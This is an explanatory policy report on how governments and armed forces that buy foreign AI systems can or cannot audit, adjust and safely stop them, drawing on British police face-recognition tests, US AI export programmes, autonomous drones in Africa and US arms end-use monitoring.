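# Supplying powerful AI to recipients who cannot oversee it

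## What does it mean to supply AI to someone who cannot oversee it?

Governments and armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) built by foreign companies. Police use it for facial recognition, ministries use it to draft and sort documents, and armies use it to fly drones. Often the company that built the system also hosts it, updates it and can withdraw it. Many users cannot test the system themselves, change how it behaves, or take it out of service without disrupting work that depends on it. If the system then does harm, it is hard to say who should answer for it. Exports of weapons and surveillance equipment raised earlier versions of this question, as did the storage of government records on foreign cloud companies' computers.

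In a hypothetical case, a city police force licenses a face-recognition system from a company abroad. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for people on a watchlist, and reports a match when the similarity passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. After some months, officers notice that most of the false matches are of people from one ethnic minority. They cannot tell whether the fault lies in the threshold, the cameras or the photographs on which the company trained the model, and only the vendor's engineers can retune the system. The force could switch it off, but it has disbanded the unit that used to compare photographs by eye, and its watchlist is stored on the vendor's servers in the vendor's format.

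### The parties and the powers

The vendor here is the *supplier*, the company that builds, hosts or maintains the system. Its home government is the *supplier state*, which has legal power over the company and can forbid or license its exports. The police force is the *recipient*, a term that also covers ministries, armies and any other public body using a system that someone else supplies. The people whose faces the cameras capture are not party to any of the contracts.

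Oversight of the system consists of the power to audit it, adjust it and stop it safely. To *audit* it is to find out what it does through independent testing and inspection. The police force would need a set of local photographs with known identities, permission to run them through the software, and someone able to interpret the error rates. To *adjust* it is to change its settings, rules or training so that it behaves differently. A *safe stop* means taking it out of use while its work continues by other means and its data stay protected. Almost any recipient can switch a system off, but far fewer can do so safely, and the difference matters most for the systems a government relies on most.

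*Oversight capacity* is the staff, access, legal authority and money a recipient needs to use all of these powers. A force that can prove its system is biased but cannot retune it must either tolerate the bias or switch the system off.

### How the form of delivery divides the powers

A supplier can deliver AI in several ways. In a *hosted deployment* the model runs on the supplier's or a cloud company's computers and the recipient reaches it over a network. In a *managed on-site deployment* the system runs on the recipient's premises, but the supplier still maintains and updates it. With *transferred weights* the recipient holds the numbers that make up the trained model and can run it alone. Or the AI may come *embedded* in a weapon or other device. Contracts vary, but the usual division of powers looks like this:

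| Form of delivery | Audit | Adjust | Safe stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted deployment | Supplier in full; recipient can test only what goes in and what comes out | Supplier; recipient can change the settings that the supplier exposes | Recipient, if it has a substitute and can get its data back; supplier or supplier state can also cut access without warning |
| Managed on-site deployment | Shared; recipient can also watch logs and network traffic, but the supplier controls access to model and code | Supplier, through updates; recipient can sometimes refuse one | Recipient, if it has a substitute; its data are already on its premises |
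| Transferred weights | Recipient, if it has the staff and computers; the supplier keeps the knowledge of how it trained the model | Recipient, by further training | Recipient; the supplier can no longer recall the model |
| Embedded in a weapon or device | Supplier in full; recipient can run field trials | Supplier, through new software; recipient sets the mission | Recipient before launch; after launch only if a control link exists |

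Hosted deployment leaves the recipient most exposed to decisions made elsewhere. Access can end for reasons unrelated to the recipient's conduct, and it can end quickly, as the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models showed. Transferring the weights removes that exposure, but the supplier can then no longer repair faults it discovers later, so a recipient with no engineers of its own may be worse off with the weights than without them.

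Embedded AI is a difficult case because physical possession is easily mistaken for control. *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa* (Oyewole, Isike and colleagues, 2025) describes the Kargu-2, a quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. It weighs about seven kilograms and carries cameras, onboard AI and a warhead of roughly one kilogram. Libya's Government of National Accord used it in 2020 against the retreating forces of General Khalifa Haftar. A United Nations panel of experts reported the following year that the weapon's programming let it attack without a data link to its operator, but the panel did not make clear whether any particular strike happened that way. Once a weapon is launched in that mode, the army that owns it has no power over it. The army's last chance to find a fault is to test the software before launch, and that software was written by a company in another country.

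An older accident shows that people can own a weapon and have little control over it. In October 2007, a computerised twin 35-millimetre cannon began firing out of control during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, killing nine soldiers and injuring fourteen. The gun was automated but contained no learned model, and the soldiers beside it still could not stop it in time. The accounts that Oyewole and colleagues cite do not establish whether the cause was a software error or a mechanical failure.

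### Capacity is relative to the system

A recipient's ability to oversee AI depends partly on the system, so it would be a mistake to sort countries into those that can oversee AI and those that cannot. A police force might be able to check a number-plate reader, which is either right or wrong about each plate, but not a general-purpose model that summarises witness statements. Its ability can also shrink while its staff and budget stay the same, because the supplier has replaced the model since the last audit.

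Overseeing AI takes expertise, access and legal authority, and having one does not make up for lacking another. A government may employ excellent machine-learning researchers and still learn little about a hosted model if the supplier withholds the weights and logs. Another may download a model whose weights are public but employ nobody who knows how to examine it. A third may have both the engineers and the access, but its contract forbids them to inspect the code, or no law entitles the state's auditors to see the results.

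Weak states are nonetheless more likely to lack several ingredients of oversight at once. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies develop advanced models mainly in the Global North and China, while many countries of the Global South contend with weak state institutions, scarce capital and recurring armed conflict. Those problems take up the attention and money needed to oversee a new technology. As a result, states buying AI-enabled weapons depend on suppliers' claims about how a system identifies targets, when it withholds force and whether its safeguards are still active, and they often have no independent way to verify those claims (The Future Society, *Buyer Beware*, 2026, drawing on a policy brief about AI-enabled weapons in Africa).

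Wealth can provide some of what a state needs to oversee AI. In November 2026, Washington agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI). With that many chips, a state can run models on its own hardware. But the chips do not come with model weights or people who know how to test models, and a supplier can refuse a rich customer access to its model as easily as a poor one.

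### The scale of supply

Governments now promote this trade as well as permit it. The United States does so mainly through the American AI Exports Program. According to Abrams, in *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, the program stems from Executive Order 14320, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, and was launched that October. The International Trade Administration then announced two tracks in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). "Pre-set" consortia are standing teams of companies that offer a complete package to any suitable buyer, while "on-demand" consortia form around a particular deal and supply only the parts it needs.

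The call for pre-set proposals opened on 1 April 2026 and closed at the end of June, after companies had submitted 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). The Commerce Department designated the first 33 consortia on 16 November, having by then renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments and companies from a "menu", and that packages that are sold get faster export-control review and priority referral for federal financing. Applications for on-demand deals opened on 30 November.

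Each package has to cover five layers: hardware and cloud infrastructure, data pipelines, models, security, and applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists defence and government administration as example applications. Salesforce's package is almost purely a hosted deployment. It runs on the company's own cloud architecture on American infrastructure, and its AI agents use both Salesforce's models and other companies' models. A ministry that bought it would therefore depend on Salesforce's suppliers as well as on Salesforce. If an agent built on another company's model misbehaved, Salesforce might have to ask that company to fix the problem.

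The programme requires almost nothing on recipient oversight. Applicants must explain at a high level who will build, own, operate, deliver and support the package, and must describe its privacy and security measures. Officials weigh compliance with the programme's rules, the aims of the executive order, national security and cybersecurity. The security heading covers end use and end users, but this concerns what the buyer might do with the system. Neither the required contents nor the criteria include the buyer's ability to audit, adjust or safely stop what it buys. Workforce training and "capacity-building" are listed as optional extras.

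Americans must normally own at least 51 per cent of the entity that holds the rights to a model in a package. An open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to run, can be exempt if a qualifying American-owned company handles deployment, fine-tuning, security and support. The buyer could in principle hold the weights and retrain the model itself, but the package would come with an American company already fine-tuning it, which makes it look much more like a managed deployment. However, in exceptional cases a company from the buyer's own country may supply the hardware or the models for a package sold there, which could keep some of the expertise in that country.

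The American AI export programme is meant to promote exports, so it would be odd to expect it to do much more. CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* quotes the executive order as aiming to "secure our continued technological dominance". At the April launch, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke of sharing a "sovereign AI stack with the world" and of cementing America's position as the "indispensable engine" of AI, according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). These aims conflict for a recipient, because it cannot safely stop using a supplier that is truly indispensable. The programme's defenders can fairly reply that many buyers would otherwise depend on Chinese systems, which those buyers may be no better able to inspect.

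The supplier state also keeps the power to refuse. Three days after the designations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended licence requirements for advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, on the ground that chips sold there are more likely than usual to end up with someone else. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian one can. The rule may help against smuggling, but it also nudges Brazilian public bodies towards systems hosted by American suppliers.

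Oyewole and colleagues searched the arms-transfer database of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for drones delivered to Africa between 2000 and 2024, then checked manufacturers' records and the military press for autonomous features. They found that the African Union and nineteen African states had 167 drones with such features, worth about $404 million. Turkey supplied 78 of them and China 53. The count excludes surveillance technology, but a separate tally covers spending on it in eleven African countries.

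The Future Society cautions that 167 is not a definitive count of AI-enabled weapons, and the inventory shows why. For at least 106 of the aircraft, including 64 Turkish Bayraktar TB-2s, it lists only flight features: taxiing, take-off, following waypoints and landing. It lists automatic target recognition for only one aircraft, an Aksungur in Chad, and autonomous missions that include precision strikes for four Chinese WJ-700s in Algeria. The count also leaves out some weapons, such as the Kargu-2, whose purchase by Libya came to light only because UN experts were monitoring an arms embargo. The number is best read as a measure of how many aircraft African forces fly on software written by others. It is weak evidence of how many of those aircraft can choose a target.

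Suppose, finally, that the invented police force arrests the wrong man because of a false match. The force used the system but could not correct it. The supplier could have corrected it, but made no arrest and may never have heard of the error. The supplier's government could have refused the export or attached conditions to it, but knows nothing of the man. Each can blame another with some justification. When a government builds and runs its own system, those who use it, those who can change it and those who can forbid it all belong to one state, whose courts or parliament can in principle hold them to account. When the system comes from abroad, they are three separate parties under at least two legal systems, and the man's own courts may have power over only the police force, which could not have fixed the fault.

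## Can the recipient test and adjust the system?

The hypothetical police force had its best chance of finding the fault before it signed the contract. Buyers of complicated equipment usually run an acceptance test, which the product must pass before they take delivery. An army can test a lorry once and then maintain it, but an AI supplier may replace the model several times a year, so the force would need to keep repeating the test for as long as it used the system.

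### The acceptance test, step by step

The force first writes requirements that the system could fail in a trial. "Accurate and unbiased" is useless because the supplier can defend almost any result as accurate enough. A better requirement would be that the software flags no more than one innocent passer-by in 10,000, both overall and within each of the city's main ethnic groups, when tested on pictures from the force's own cameras with 2,000 people on the watchlist. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) advises armed forces to settle such requirements before inviting bids, since safeguards are hard to add afterwards. Writing them takes someone who understands both policing and error rates. A force without such a person will probably copy the supplier's advertised figures, and the system will then pass the trial.

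The contract also has to let the force's testers run thousands of their own pictures through the software, see the scores it produces, know which version produced them, and show the results to the state's auditors. A supplier has little reason to grant any of this once it has been paid. *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026) lists audit rights among the things a state should check before buying, along with remote updates, subcontractors and the supplier's legal obligations to its own government. If the contract omits access, the supplier runs the rest of the test itself and gives the force a report.

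Local test data usually take the most work. The force needs pictures of people whose identities it knows, taken by the cameras it will use, with enough people from each ethnic group to count the model's errors for each group separately. It should also withhold the pictures from the supplier, which could otherwise tune the model to them. This is difficult when the supplier hosts the model, because the force can only test it by sending it the pictures. The test pictures should be as poor in quality as the ones officers will upload, because a test on passport photographs would not show how the model handles bad images. British police inspectors found officers uploading blurred images and images with several faces in them, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Guardian*.

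In the trials, testers measure two rates. The hit rate is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system recognises when they walk past. The false-match rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom it flags. Testers also need to watch the officers, because human review gives no protection when an officer accepts every alert. A force with no statisticians can hire an outside laboratory, as the British police do, but it still needs someone who can tell whether the laboratory tested the right thing.

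The force should set the pass mark before it sees any results. Otherwise, pressure to deploy will influence where the mark is set. An average error rate is a poor pass mark because it can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose the limit is one false alert per 10,000 innocent passers-by, and the system meets it overall. If a minority makes up a tenth of passers-by and its false-alert rate is ten times everyone else's, about 53 of every 100 false alerts fall on that minority. The force also needs a remedy if the system fails, such as the right to refuse delivery. It may still have to accept a failing system if it has already disbanded its old unit.

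Once the supplier updates the model, the test results describe software that the force no longer uses. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made this point to members of parliament when he called tests of the Metropolitan Police's system "a snapshot of a single version of a single system", according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Goussac and Boulanin note that buying AI as a continuously updated cloud service undermines the usual assumption that a buyer receives a finished product. The force therefore needs advance notice of updates and time to run the old and new versions side by side. If it cannot get either, it can at least run the same few hundred pictures through the system every morning. A change in the scores would show that the system had changed, but not whether it had improved.

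### What each level of access reveals

Testers who can only query a system choose the inputs and read the outputs. They can learn a lot this way about a narrow task such as face matching, particularly if the software returns its similarity scores, because they can then calculate the error rates at every threshold from one run. If it returns only "match" or "no match", the supplier has to change the threshold and the testers have to repeat the run for each setting. Queries do not explain why an error occurred, and they cover only the inputs that someone thought to try, so testers could miss concealed behaviour triggered by a rare input, however many queries they run.

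Logs record how many alerts the system raised in real use, at what threshold and under which version, and what officers did next. A log could reveal that someone lowered the threshold during use, which no acceptance test would. But the force cannot calculate its hit rate from logs, because when a wanted person walks past unrecognised, the log contains no alert. To measure the hit rate, it has to send volunteers whose faces are in the system past the cameras. The supplier's documentation can help testers decide what to test. If the training photographs included few dark-skinned women, for example, the force should collect more test pictures of them. The force would need other evidence to confirm the documentation, since it is the supplier's own account.

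A recipient that has the weights can run as many trials as its computers allow, on a version that nobody else can change, without showing its test data to anyone. Specialists can also search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, and retrain it. They may still not learn why it fails. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) describes one common method of explaining a complicated model, which is to fit a simpler, readable model to its outputs. The simpler model is an approximation and may miss much of what goes on inside the original.

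Police buying a face matcher could probably answer most of their questions about it with good logs and queries that return scores. Queries are less useful to a ministry buying a general-purpose model, because its staff will enter prompts that no tester foresaw.

Governments seem to want the supplier's information more than they want outside auditors. In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina reports on an exercise that the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research ran at five regional consultations on military AI, which Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands held in 2025. Participants played officials who had two months to buy three AI systems, and each chose three of ten safeguards for each system. For an electronic-warfare system, participants in every region favored the same three: full access to training data and test records, complete control of maintenance, and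 a duty on the supplier to keep the system reliable. Independent third-party review got few votes in every region. These were votes in a game by whoever attended, so they are weak evidence of national policy. Afina also acknowledges that the last two of the favored safeguards are hard to combine, because a buyer that takes over all the maintenance can hardly hold the supplier responsible for reliability.

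### How many clean trials are enough?

If a system completes 100 independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 per cent. The chance of n trials with no failure is (1 − p)^n, where p is the true failure rate. Statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would make a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. When p is small, the largest value not ruled out is about 3 divided by n. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials with no failures.

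A single failure raises the number of trials required to about 4,700. Even a system whose true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the buyer allows, has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. A sensible buyer therefore plans for more trials and allows a few failures. Testing has to start again whenever the model changes, so monthly updates require at least 36,000 trials a year.

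A clean record can be weak evidence that a system works. In November 2025, a facial recognition system at the Welsh port of Holyhead scanned 2,038 faces over three days against a watchlist of 1,942 people and raised no alerts, according to the British government log *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*. By the 3/n rule, the false-match rate could still have been as high as 1 in 680. At that rate, scanning a million faces would produce nearly 1,500 false alerts. The hit rate can't be estimated from the log either, because nobody knows whether anyone on the watchlist was among the passengers.

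The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, but passengers on ten sailings, seen by one camera in one port, are more alike than a random sample would be. Three thousand pictures of the same hundred people would be even less independent. The invented police force set a limit of one false match in 10,000 for each ethnic group, so it would need to test about 30,000 different faces from every group without a false match. Few city forces could collect that many, so this one would have to accept a looser standard or share the work with other forces.

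A computer can compare faces overnight, but testing a weapon may require flying it, and a live-fire trial uses up the munition. An army could run most of its 3,000 trials in simulation, but it would then need to show that the simulator resembles its own terrain and weather, and the supplier may have built the simulator too.

### What military buyers can check

Goussac and Boulanin's February 2026 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute is useful because armed forces ought to be among the better-equipped buyers. They reviewed public statements, policy documents and academic work, held a closed workshop, and interviewed selected procurement officials and other experts. Their case studies are Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom, which they do not present as typical.

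They conclude that a state has to maintain or oversee an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims. They derive this from the law on armed conflict, including the duty to review new weapons, and from the principles on military AI that governments have endorsed, such as reliability and the reduction of bias. They did not measure any ministry's testing capacity, but they list a shortage of skilled workers among the problems that "some militaries", which they do not name, face when buying AI. They also observe that testing machine-learning systems is expensive and gives only a partial picture of how those systems fail.

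Goussac and Boulanin's cases suggest that having money does not ensure that a recipient can test a system properly. American policy requires rigorous verification and realistic testing of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, begun in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, and Goussac and Boulanin could not establish from public documents how thorough reviews would fit into the shortened timetable. In November 2025, Britain began piloting an "AI Model Arena", where its defence ministry can score competing models against its own benchmarks. In Ukraine, military units can buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. The state reportedly reviews those products for legality and ethics, but has published few details of how it does so.

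These countries have engineers and laboratories, and the United States also has great power over its suppliers. For buyers with fewer of these advantages, Goussac and Boulanin suggest either building expertise inside the procurement agency or relying on trusted outside evaluators. Outside evaluators would help a small defence ministry most, and a test centre shared by several countries might spread the cost. The ministry would still need a few people who can write the requirements and understand the results. Afina reports that participants in the 2025 regional consultations wanted states to run or at least approve the tests of foreign systems, but acknowledged that many developing countries lack the resources.

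The shortage is easiest to see in Africa. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. No African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. The percentage includes any kind of government action, so the share of states able to run a full acceptance test is presumably smaller.

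### Performance away from home

AI does not work equally well everywhere, which makes a supplier's own test results matter more. The best recent evidence of this unevenness comes from Britain, a rich recipient that buys much of its police technology abroad. POST, the British parliament's science office, lists the Japanese company NEC, the German company Cognitec and the French company Idemia among the suppliers of face recognition to British police forces.

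Police use Cognitec's software to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software for the government. If the right person was in the database, the software returned a match in over 99 per cent of searches, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results. But Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, at a threshold of 0.8, the software's performance differed significantly by sex, skin colour and age. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that, at some settings, the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women.

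This system would have satisfied a buyer that asked only for a high hit rate. The results do not prove that using the system in another country caused the problem, because a test in one country cannot show whether a German force with a similar mix of people would have seen the same errors. Foreign software does not always do badly. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that the same laboratory tested a live system from Corsight, an Israeli company, and found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups at two of the three thresholds it examined. However, false matches are rare at high thresholds, so a test can miss a real difference because it has few errors to count.

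There is less evidence on language and terrain. Segun and colleagues want standard tests in more than 25 African languages, which would give buyers measurements they now lack. At the regional consultations that Afina describes, many participants worried that surveillance drones might have been trained on data unlike the places where they would fly, and asked to see that data. Both concerns are reasonable, since models generally perform best on material similar to their training data. But a ministry cannot use these concerns to estimate how much worse its own system will perform, and would have to measure that itself.

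### Who moves the threshold?

If a test reveals a fault, the recipient has to correct it. The simplest adjustment in face recognition is to change the threshold, and the effects are easy to calculate. Suppose a million people pass the cameras in a day and 50 of them are on the watchlist.

| Threshold | False-match rate | Hit rate | Wanted people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
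|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| Higher | 1 in 100,000 | 80% | 40 | about 10 | 80% |

At the lower setting, the software wrongly flags only one innocent face in 10,000, but most alerts are still wrong because there are far more innocent people than wanted ones. Raising the threshold spares about 90 people a day from a false alert but lets five more wanted people walk past. Whether that is a good exchange depends on whether the five are suspected of murder or of not paying fines, and an engineer has no special authority to decide that.

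The numbers are realistic. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports 117 arrests from 2.2 million scans in Essex over 2024 and 2025, about 53 per million. In London, 1.7 million scans in the first four months of 2026 led to 44 arrests, about 26 per million. Arrests are only a rough guide to how many wanted people passed the cameras, since the cameras miss some and officers do not arrest everyone they identify.

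In the invented city, the chief of police may decide where the threshold should be, but only the supplier's engineers can move it. They could also move it without asking, perhaps to stop complaints about missed suspects. The police can change the error rate by accident. Each face is compared with everyone on the watchlist, so doubling the list roughly doubles the number of false matches. An officer who adds 2,000 names may not know that this changes the error rate about as much as many threshold changes do.

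Someone also has to notice that a setting is wrong. Investigators notice when searches stop producing suspects, and they complain. An innocent person whose photograph appears in a list of possible matches may never find out. The people in charge therefore hear more complaints that the threshold is too high than that it is too low, and are more likely to lower it than raise it.

Something like this happened with the Police National Database. Wilding and Boffey obtained documents showing that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent, forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. The drop does not show how many good leads the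 police lost, because the figures include searches that suggested the wrong person. The Home Office and the council later refused to disclose the current threshold.

Unlike the invented force, the recipient here had a national laboratory to find the fault and could change the setting in practice, but it chose to change it back. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, was also slow to learn of the bias. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says the ICO heard of it only in late November 2025, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies.

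The Home Office defends these searches by saying that trained staff check every match before anyone acts on it. That is a real safeguard, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from them. But nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match. Bot Mutiny reports that inspectors also found investigators who did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries.

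Changing the threshold can only trade one kind of error for another. To get fewer biased matches without losing so many leads, the police needed a better model, which had to be bought. The Home Office bought a new algorithm from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory tested it before it went into service, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that evaluation. The government judged that police could use it at settings with no significant difference between groups. It planned operational trials for early 2026, more than four years after it had last upgraded the old software. A smaller customer without the money for another procurement competition might have to wait for its existing supplier to fix the model.

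Some forces do find faults and act on them. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog for police use of the technology. Unless forces have to give the watchdog their thresholds and test results, it will rely on them to volunteer the information, as the data-protection regulator did.

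## What does end-use monitoring of arms check, and what does it miss?

If a recipient cannot check an AI system, the supplier state might do some of the checking. Governments that export weapons already claim a right to know what happens to them, and the United States, the largest exporter, sends officials abroad to find out. Checking how a recipient stores, passes on and uses what it received is called *end-use monitoring*. American auditors have examined this monitoring closely in recent years, so there is good evidence about what it catches.

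### From the contract to the depot

Under the Arms Export Control Act and the Foreign Assistance Act, a recipient can break the rules in three ways. It can use a weapon for a purpose the United States has not authorised, transfer it to someone the United States has not approved, or fail to guard it properly. If the sales agreement names no purposes, the purposes listed in the law apply. These include legitimate self-defence and internal security, a term broad enough to cover much of what a police force does.

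Before delivery, the recipient must agree in writing to four conditions. *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter in the manual of the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), the Pentagon body that administers arms transfers, lists them. The recipient must use the items only for their intended purpose, get written American consent before passing them to anyone outside its own government, guard them about as well as the United States would, and let American officials observe how it uses them. Since late 1999, agreements to sell items on the US munitions list have also had to give the United States the right to verify credible reports of misuse.

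Two programmes check whether recipients of US arms keep their commitments. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry covers transfers between governments, and the State Department's Blue Lantern covers weapons that companies sell abroad under licence. An AI company selling to a foreign army would probably make a licensed commercial sale. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the public learns less about these sales because the government usually does not publish the notices it sends Congress, in order to protect market-sensitive information.

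Most weapons receive only *routine* monitoring. American embassy staff must observe some American-supplied equipment at least once a quarter, and they usually do so while on other business. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, accompanied officials who saw some helicopters under maintenance and then filled in a form reporting no violation. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) also describes an official who noticed vehicle markings suggesting that the army had given the vehicles to an unauthorised unit.

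*Enhanced* monitoring covers more sensitive items, such as Stinger and Javelin missiles. Before delivery, American inspectors normally certify the recipient's storage site, and the recipient must correct any weakness or compensate for it. Embassy staff then visit every year to check the site's security and count the items by serial number. One official told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and, if one was broken, checked the missile for tampering. In a war zone that DSCA has declared hostile, the recipient may count the items itself and send in the list.

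DSCA also sends teams to assess the embassy's work and the recipient's. It tells the embassy 90 days ahead which items it wants to see, and the embassy arranges the visit with the recipient. This notice is sensible for a stock-check, but it gives a dishonest recipient time to prepare. When intelligence or other reports suggest misuse, DSCA can order a more focused inspection and carry it out as quickly as travel permits.

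Embassy staff who suspect a breach must report it to the State Department, DSCA and the regional military command. The State Department investigates and decides what to do. It must tell Congress promptly when it receives information that a *substantial* violation may have occurred, which can mean one that involves many weapons or has grave consequences. It must also report any unauthorised transfer that has occurred. If the President or Congress finds a substantial violation, the recipient can receive no more weapons until the President determines that the violation has ended and accepts assurances that it will not recur. The President can let sales continue by certifying that a halt would significantly harm American security, though Congress can override this.

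Most other exporters rely mainly on an *end-user certificate*, in which the buyer names who will use the weapons and usually promises not to re-export them without permission. A few also inspect the weapons after delivery. Switzerland started inspections after Swiss hand grenades sold to the United Arab Emirates were found in Syria in 2012, and Germany began with a pilot scheme in 2015. Both countries mainly check that the buyer still has the weapons.

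### What the auditors found

GAO's September 2025 report covers incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. Its auditors chose 12 incidents of varied types to examine closely, interviewed officials at ten embassies and visited five countries. The 12 incidents do not represent the rest, but GAO took its caseload figures from DSCA's own tracker, which listed 158 possible violations in February 2025. The tracker is incomplete, since GAO found three more that other sources had reported directly to the State Department.

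The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. In one, the recipient had not properly secured American equipment. In the other two, which happened in the same country, a hostile armed group ended up driving American vehicles. An incident can be as minor as the wrong lock on a storeroom door, so a low ratio of reports to incidents is not necessarily a failure. But for most of the other incidents, the department could not show that it had considered whether they met the legal test for reporting. Of the 53 cases still open, it had known about 23 for more than three years.

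Some neglected cases were serious. According to the tracker, an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile whose serial number was on record, but the responsible official told GAO that he had not investigated. In another case, the official did not remember an allegation that a military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation. While the 12 selected incidents were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved. Evidently, an open investigation does not always delay a large sale, though these sales were not necessarily wrong, since some of the incidents may have been minor.

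GAO's most relevant finding for AI, from 2022, is that the Pentagon's monitoring was not designed to detect recipients using weapons for unauthorised purposes. GAO's *Human Rights* (2025) repeats this finding and reports officials' confirmation that neither Golden Sentry nor Blue Lantern was intended to monitor actual use. GAO had earlier learned that officials investigated no allegations of misuse of Pentagon-supplied equipment in Honduras or El Salvador from 2017 to 2021, although there were reports that Honduran military police had injured and killed civilians with American rifles, which could have passed every inventory.

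The Arms Export Control Act requires a monitoring programme that gives "reasonable assurance", as far as practicable, that recipients respect limits on the purposes for which they use arms, as well as limits on transfer and security. A stock-check alone may not reveal how soldiers behave. GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether its Golden Sentry programme provides this assurance, and by September 2024 officials were still arranging a study.

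In 2023, the State Department set up a separate process for reports that foreign forces had harmed civilians with American weapons. It received 617 reports between August 2023 and December 2024, and by the end of that period it had not finished investigating any that it considered credible. Officials said they needed more resources. The process accepts reports only from within the American government, so the United Nations cannot submit one. The State Department told GAO that considering outside allegations would be impractical.

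The physical counts have a mixed record. In Ukraine, the share of enhanced-monitoring items with overdue inventories fell from 60 per cent in June 2023 to 12 per cent in May 2024, according to the Pentagon inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024). An item is overdue if nobody counts it within 90 days of its entry in the database, or if a year passes since the last count. The improvement is more impressive because the value of all such items in Ukraine rose from about $1.7 billion to $2.6 billion over the same period.

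Much of the improvement came from the Ukrainians' own quarterly reports. When they listed a missile as fired, lost or destroyed, American staff marked it inactive and it stopped being overdue. That is reasonable, since nobody can count a missile that has exploded, but it means that part of the improvement came from updating records rather than counting more weapons. Self-reporting also produced errors. The Ukrainians listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or used up, but later reported having them on hand. Thirty per cent of the items that other countries had passed on to Ukraine with American permission had no inventory data.

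Record-keeping in Israel got worse during the war in Gaza. Noury reports in *Defense News* that, according to the inspector general, the Pentagon had records for only 44 per cent of the items subject to enhanced monitoring by November 2024, down from 69 per cent before the war. Officials could not track 42 deliveries, containing more than four million munitions, because Israeli forces had already deployed much of the equipment. The inspector general blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. The percentages for both countries do not show whether anyone used the weapons lawfully.

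### Executive Order 14383

President Trump signed Executive Order 14383 on 6 February 2026, mainly to use arms exports to expand American weapons production. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), also gave the Pentagon 90 days to write clear criteria for which weapons need enhanced monitoring. It required the Pentagon and the State and Commerce departments to coordinate their monitoring, and required a plan to cut back the "onerous" process by which recipients get permission to pass weapons on.

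DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (13 May 2026) now requires a military department that wants enhanced monitoring for an item to have a general, an admiral or a senior civilian sign the request. The department must consider whether a leak would deprive the United States of a critical technical advantage, whether it would compromise American encryption, and whether terrorists or saboteurs could easily carry and hide the item. These criteria all concern the item reaching the wrong hands, and none covers the danger that its rightful owner will misuse it.

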